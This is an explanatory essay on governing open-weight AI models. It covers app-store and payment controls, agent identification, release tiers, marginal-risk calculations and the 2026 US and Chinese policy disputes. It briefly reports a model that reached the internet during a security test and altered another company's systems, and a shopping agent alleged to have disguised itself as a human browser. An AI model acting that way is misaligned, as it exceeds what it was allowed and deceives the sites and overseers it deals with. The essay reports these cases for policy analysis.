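App stores mostly control convenient, ready-made products. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could make fake nude images of people. Apple removed 28 after the report, and Google suspended several. Both companies review apps before listing them, so the number that got through suggests that the reviews were lax or that many of the apps looked innocent. The same app may do ordinary photo editing or undress people in photos, depending on what the user asks for.

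Removing an app from stores can also leave the product working. In February 2025, DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads of its app in South Korea while the country's privacy regulator investigated it. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. DeepSeek's weights also remained available on Hugging Face throughout, though private copies didn't raise the regulator's concern about user data going to China. The stores offered the app again in April.

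#### Payment firms

Payment firms see little of what a service does, but they can put a lot of pressure on a business. In April 2025, Civitai tightened its content rules after demands from payment firms, which complaints from researchers had not led it to do. Its card processor still dropped it in May because it allowed AI-generated explicit content. The company stayed online and turned to other forms of payment, including cryptocurrency.

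Cutting off payments works only on people who are selling something. A volunteer who uploads a model for free has no income to lose. Payment firms also tend to avoid whole categories of business that carry legal or reputational risk, including lawful ones. Unlike a court, a card company doesn't have to give its reasons or hear an appeal.

### Identifying AI agents

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by browsing websites, placing orders or sending messages. Even when nobody can see the computer an agent runs on, the operators of the sites it visits can see its requests. Some researchers and companies therefore want agents to identify themselves.

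Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system should be able to carry an identifier. A business dealing with an AI agent could use the identifier to look up details such as who was responsible for the agent, what tests the system had passed and whether it had caused incidents before. If an agent booked 500 hotel rooms by mistake, for example, the hotel could find and contact the person or company responsible.

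The internet company Cloudflare has promoted a technical version called Web Bot Auth. An agent signs each request it sends to a website, using the same kind of signature that signed metadata uses for files. The website checks the signature and can then admit the agent, limit what it does or block it. The signature identifies the operator responsible for the agent, but not necessarily the customer who gave the instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025.

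A valid signature identifies a registered agent, but a website can infer almost nothing from a missing one, because most unsigned requests come from people using ordinary browsers and an agent can use an ordinary browser too. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent had disguised itself as a person using Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user has the same rights as the user and needn't identify itself separately. Amazon had a company to sue, but when someone runs an agent at home on an open-weight model, there is no provider that could be made to register it, and that person controls the software that would sign its requests.

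Websites could instead ask people to prove that they are human. Steven Adler and colleagues suggested "personhood credentials" in 2024. A government or other trusted body would give each person one credential, which they could use to prove to a website that they were a real person without revealing their identity. The holder could still lend the credential to an agent. But if a site allowed only one account per credential, someone who wanted 10,000 fake accounts would need the credentials of 10,000 people, which would make mass deception much more expensive.

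The burden would fall on everyone else, including people who couldn't get a credential or didn't trust the issuer. Many sites would probably ask for one only before risky actions, such as opening an account or moving money, so an unregistered agent could still read public pages. It could also act through its owner's accounts, and if it worked at about the speed of a person, the site would have little reason to suspect it.

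## If tracking fails, should release be restricted or should society adapt?

Companies can watch many of the places where people get and run models, but they can't see a small model running on someone's own computer. Most people in the debate over open weights accept this, including companies that publish open models, but they disagree about what to do. Some want to stop developers from publishing dangerous models. Others would let developers publish and watch for signs of harm. A third group expects models to spread whatever governments do, and would focus on defences or rules for users.

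A government could both restrict release and help society adapt. How much it should rely on each depends mostly on how much harm a release would enable beyond what people can already do, and on how long a restriction would delay that harm.

### Restricting release

Publication is the last point at which anyone can make a decision that covers every copy. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, therefore proposes that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The think tank accepts that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warns that models are improving quickly and that a developer might discover a dangerous ability only after publishing the model. It also points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

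Toh and Jain offer a more detailed scheme with three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training, with deliberately limited abilities | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| Exploration | Research, development and business use | Mostly identified users, with stricter checks for more capable models | Open or restricted |
| Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with a record of use | Not available for download |

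An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The model would go into the highest tier that any of the four ratings indicated.

That rule makes it harder to miss a danger, but it would also restrict many harmless models. Suppose a model belongs in the learning tier on all four counts, and each rating has an independent 10 per cent chance of being too high. There is then about a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^4) that at least one rating is too high.

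A model's autonomy is also hard to rate from its weights, because anyone who downloads the model can connect it to other software and let it act for hours. Toh and Jain would also check whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate retraining. Few current safeguards do, so a strict regulator might approve hardly any capable models for open release.

The regulator would also have to decide whether to raise the threshold for the frontier tier as models improve. If the tier covers only the best models of the day, a model that is too dangerous to publish now will become publishable in a year or two, even though its abilities haven't changed. If the threshold stays fixed, more ordinary developers will cross it as training gets cheaper. Raising the threshold makes sense only if people use the delay to prepare.

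The main objection to restriction is that users may switch to another model. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls an ability or only determines who can get it easily. One day after the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as free of borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order didn't cause its development. Customers still had an alternative, though not necessarily one as capable as Fable 5.

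### What waiting is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. It would bring benefits worth 10 if safe and do harm worth 100 if dangerous. The developer can publish it now or test it first. Testing would reveal any danger, but the delay for users would reduce the benefit by a tenth.

Publish now: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

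Test first: 0.95 × 9 = 8.55

If the test reveals a danger, the developer doesn't publish, so that case adds nothing to the value of waiting. Waiting is worth almost twice as much as publishing now, even though the model is probably safe. Publishing now also has a positive value, so a developer who only checked whether the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm would publish too early.

It could be right to host a model today even if it would be wrong to publish its weights. If the provider could spot the problem and withdraw the hosted model after only a tenth of the harm had occurred, launching immediately would be worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0, which is better than waiting.

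Now suppose the developer does publish the weights, but criminals already have other tools that are nearly as good, so the release adds only a tenth of the harm. Publishing now is again worth 9.0. If m is the share of the harm that the release adds, the two choices are equally good when:

9.5 − 5m = 8.55, so m = 0.19

People who agree on every other number should publish immediately if they think the release adds less than 19 per cent of the harm, and wait if they think it adds more. Much of the dispute over open weights is about how large this share is.

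The calculation leaves out the possibility that similar tools also reduce the benefit of a release. If the model adds only a tenth of the benefit as well as a tenth of the harm, publishing now is worth 0.45 and testing first is worth 0.855, so waiting is better again. A developer who counts only the added harm can't fairly claim the full benefit.

The example also assumes a perfect test. If testing catches only a fraction d of dangerous models, and the release brings its full benefit, waiting is better only when m × d is more than 0.19. A test that catches half of them, for instance, wouldn't justify delaying a release that adds 30 per cent of the harm. Real tests are far from perfect. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show a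 system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

If the possible harm were 1,000 instead of 100, however, publishing now would be worth −40.5, and a developer without a good test would do better not to publish at all.

### Publishing and measuring the added harm

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for estimating a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds. An analyst describes a specific threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that many had skipped steps.

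For example, a researcher might show that an open model writes convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. That doesn't establish much marginal risk, because criminals could already write such emails, and spam filters may block the new ones just as often. The researcher would need to show that criminals can now reach more people, or fool more of those they reach.

How much risk a new open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to the *Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Someone who already had one of those open models would have gained little from gpt-oss-120b on this measure,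 but someone with only a search engine might have gained a lot.

Closed models are a particularly poor baseline for judging how much risk an open model adds. A closed model may have the same knowledge, but its provider can still control who gets it. An open model could therefore add considerable risk even if its test score is the same.

Small increases in expected harm can also accumulate. If each of ten releases increases expected harm by 10 per cent over the previous one, every release looks acceptable by itself, but together they multiply it by about 2.6. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools available in a fixed year, but as newer tools spread, it would have to estimate what criminals could have done without them.

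In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open models instead of restricting them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that officials choose warning signs for each risk, decide in advance how serious a sign must be to warrant action, and prepare possible responses.

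This is good advice if officials get the warning in time. The NTIA accepted that restrictions work best if they are imposed before an ability appears in an open model. It therefore wanted the government to study the best closed models, whose abilities are likely to appear in open ones later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". But it admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

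### How much time a restriction buys

Society now has only months to adapt before open-weight models catch up with today's best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. For hacking, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in July. The two hacking estimates may be based on different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew.

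In 2024, Epoch AI found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap has probably narrowed since then, though these measures aren't directly comparable.

If a company launches a model with a new hacking ability but keeps the weights private, defenders may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download a similar model. They get more time if the company first shares the model only with trusted partners for several months, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, because the estimates count from when the public can use a model.

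An American ban on publishing weights would do little to lengthen this period. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin points out, and an American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing at home.

The value of a six-month delay could depend heavily on the threat. Six months is enough time to fix many software flaws, especially if defenders can use the stronger model to find them, but far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus.

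### Adapting to models that will spread

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that keeping dangerous abilities in a few hands becomes harder every year. At first, a government needs to control only a few large companies. As training gets cheaper, it has to control smaller firms, then universities, and eventually individuals, which would require very intrusive surveillance. Toner prefers to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During this time, researchers can study the ability while others strengthen the defences against it.

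In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting access is brittle because it can fail if a single capable developer refuses to cooperate or loses control of its weights. They argue that it also concentrates AI in a few companies, so a fault or break-in at one of them affects many more people. They favour resilience, the ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. A good email filter, for example, blocks a fraudulent message whether a person, a hosted model or a private copy of a model wrote it.

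This approach doesn't depend on finding anyone's copy, which is a great advantage. The NTIA suggested similar measures, including restrictions on dangerous physical materials, better content moderation and support for victims. Many of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving, because people already commit fraud and hack computers without AI.

But some harms are hard to adapt to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects biology to favour attackers strongly. In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, he worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Screening DNA orders would help only if the attacker needed to order DNA. Support after the event can only partly help someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

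Adaptation is also a burden, and it falls mostly on people who had no say in the release. A bank can pay for better security, but a small hospital may not manage to update its outdated software in six months. Defenders have to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one weakness.

Toner's argument therefore works best for harms that defenders can prevent quickly or repair afterwards. It is also compatible with some restrictions, because delaying a release lengthens the buffer, though the delay helps little if nobody prepares during it.

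### Making users and builders responsible

Others would focus on what people do with models. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that each person or company should answer for the decisions they control. A developer decides how to test a model and whether to publish it. A download site decides what checks to run on the files. A company that builds a product decides which data and tools the model can use. He holds users responsible for deliberate misuse.

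Buytaert compares AI safety to road safety. Carmakers have to meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm. AI products offer similar opportunities to prevent accidents. If a model proposes deleting an article from a website, the website's software can block the deletion, ask a person to approve it or keep a copy of the article.

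These rules suit companies that use open models in good faith and wouldn't require anyone to track the weights. The rules are much weaker against a criminal who downloads a model and builds the product alone. That person controls every safeguard after the download, so the law can only deter them or catch them later.

Buytaert would allow a government to block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He counts mass casualties or something comparable as catastrophic, but not fraud or ordinary abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, though he expected one eventually would.

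The requirement that blocking a model reduce the danger prevents pointless bans, but it could also stop countries from acting together. Suppose the United States and China could each publish an equally dangerous model. Each could correctly say that blocking its own model would achieve nothing while the other remained free to publish, even if blocking both would work. They would need to assess a joint restriction as well as their individual ones.

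### The American dispute of 2026

The argument over open weights became a major political dispute in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Within a day, K3 overtook Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. American officials began to consider restrictions on Chinese models.

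Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI had joined by 27 July, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. The letter eventually had more than 230 signatories, according to Buytaert.

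The signatories conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they opposed a ban. They argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that a company can recall, but published weights cannot be recalled, so it may be too late to contain a harm once it has been demonstrated.

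Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said testing should settle the question.

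Both sides had commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every model that increases demand for its chips. Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with free ones. Amodei said that protecting American AI companies from competition had never been his goal. His proposal could still prevent some releases, because a testing requirement has little effect if a developer can publish a model that fails.

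#### The exemption from federal review

Meanwhile, the White House was setting up a voluntary review of new models before their release. On 4 August, the administration told leading companies that it wouldn't safety-test open-weight models (Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026)). According to people cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the review would apply only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, though open models might face review later if their abilities advanced sharply. The White House had no plans to publish the rules (Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026)), so outsiders couldn't check which models they covered.

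The exemption for open models is odd if the review is meant to prevent irreversible mistakes, since providers can still correct closed models. It is easier to defend as a way to use limited staff. Open models usually come later, so testing closed ones first gives officials an early warning. But the warning helps only if officials act on it, and they have less time to do so as the gap between closed and open releases narrows.

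MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls for the same review of open-weight and closed models. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained access to the internet because a testing company had misconfigured the system. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights should not exempt the new model from the tests its predecessor needed.

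Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the US and give other countries the lead in open models. This is a strong objection to banning open models or placing special burdens on them. It is a weaker objection to requiring the same tests for open and closed models, though even equal rules could cost a small open developer proportionally more than a large company.

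MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He compares this to gun laws, which improve safety even though some people break them, and argues that criminals would need a download site or cloud company that American law can reach. This argument is fairly persuasive for Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, far more than a home computer can load. It is much less persuasive for a model that fits on a laptop, which people could share by BitTorrent as they did LLaMA. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts, and proposes cooperation with China.

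### Beijing's own limits on openness

China's government has also started to worry about open weights. According to CNAS, Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was to forbid public release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes how officials were moving towards a tiered system by August. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

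On 16 October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift in China's longtime support for open models and considers the implications for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to control the AI it relies on.

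Beijing had not stopped open model releases by late October. Six days after the proposal, an account affiliated with Chinese state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

The Chinese draft would do almost the reverse of what the United States did in June, when it restricted two hosted models but exempted published weights. The draft would control transfers of the technology but not hosted access. The Chinese approach makes more sense for keeping control, because a provider can still cut off a hosted model. It would also keep foreign customers dependent on Chinese companies, which may be part of its appeal to Beijing.

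If China stopped its companies from publishing their best models, the gap between open and closed models could widen considerably more than under an American ban.
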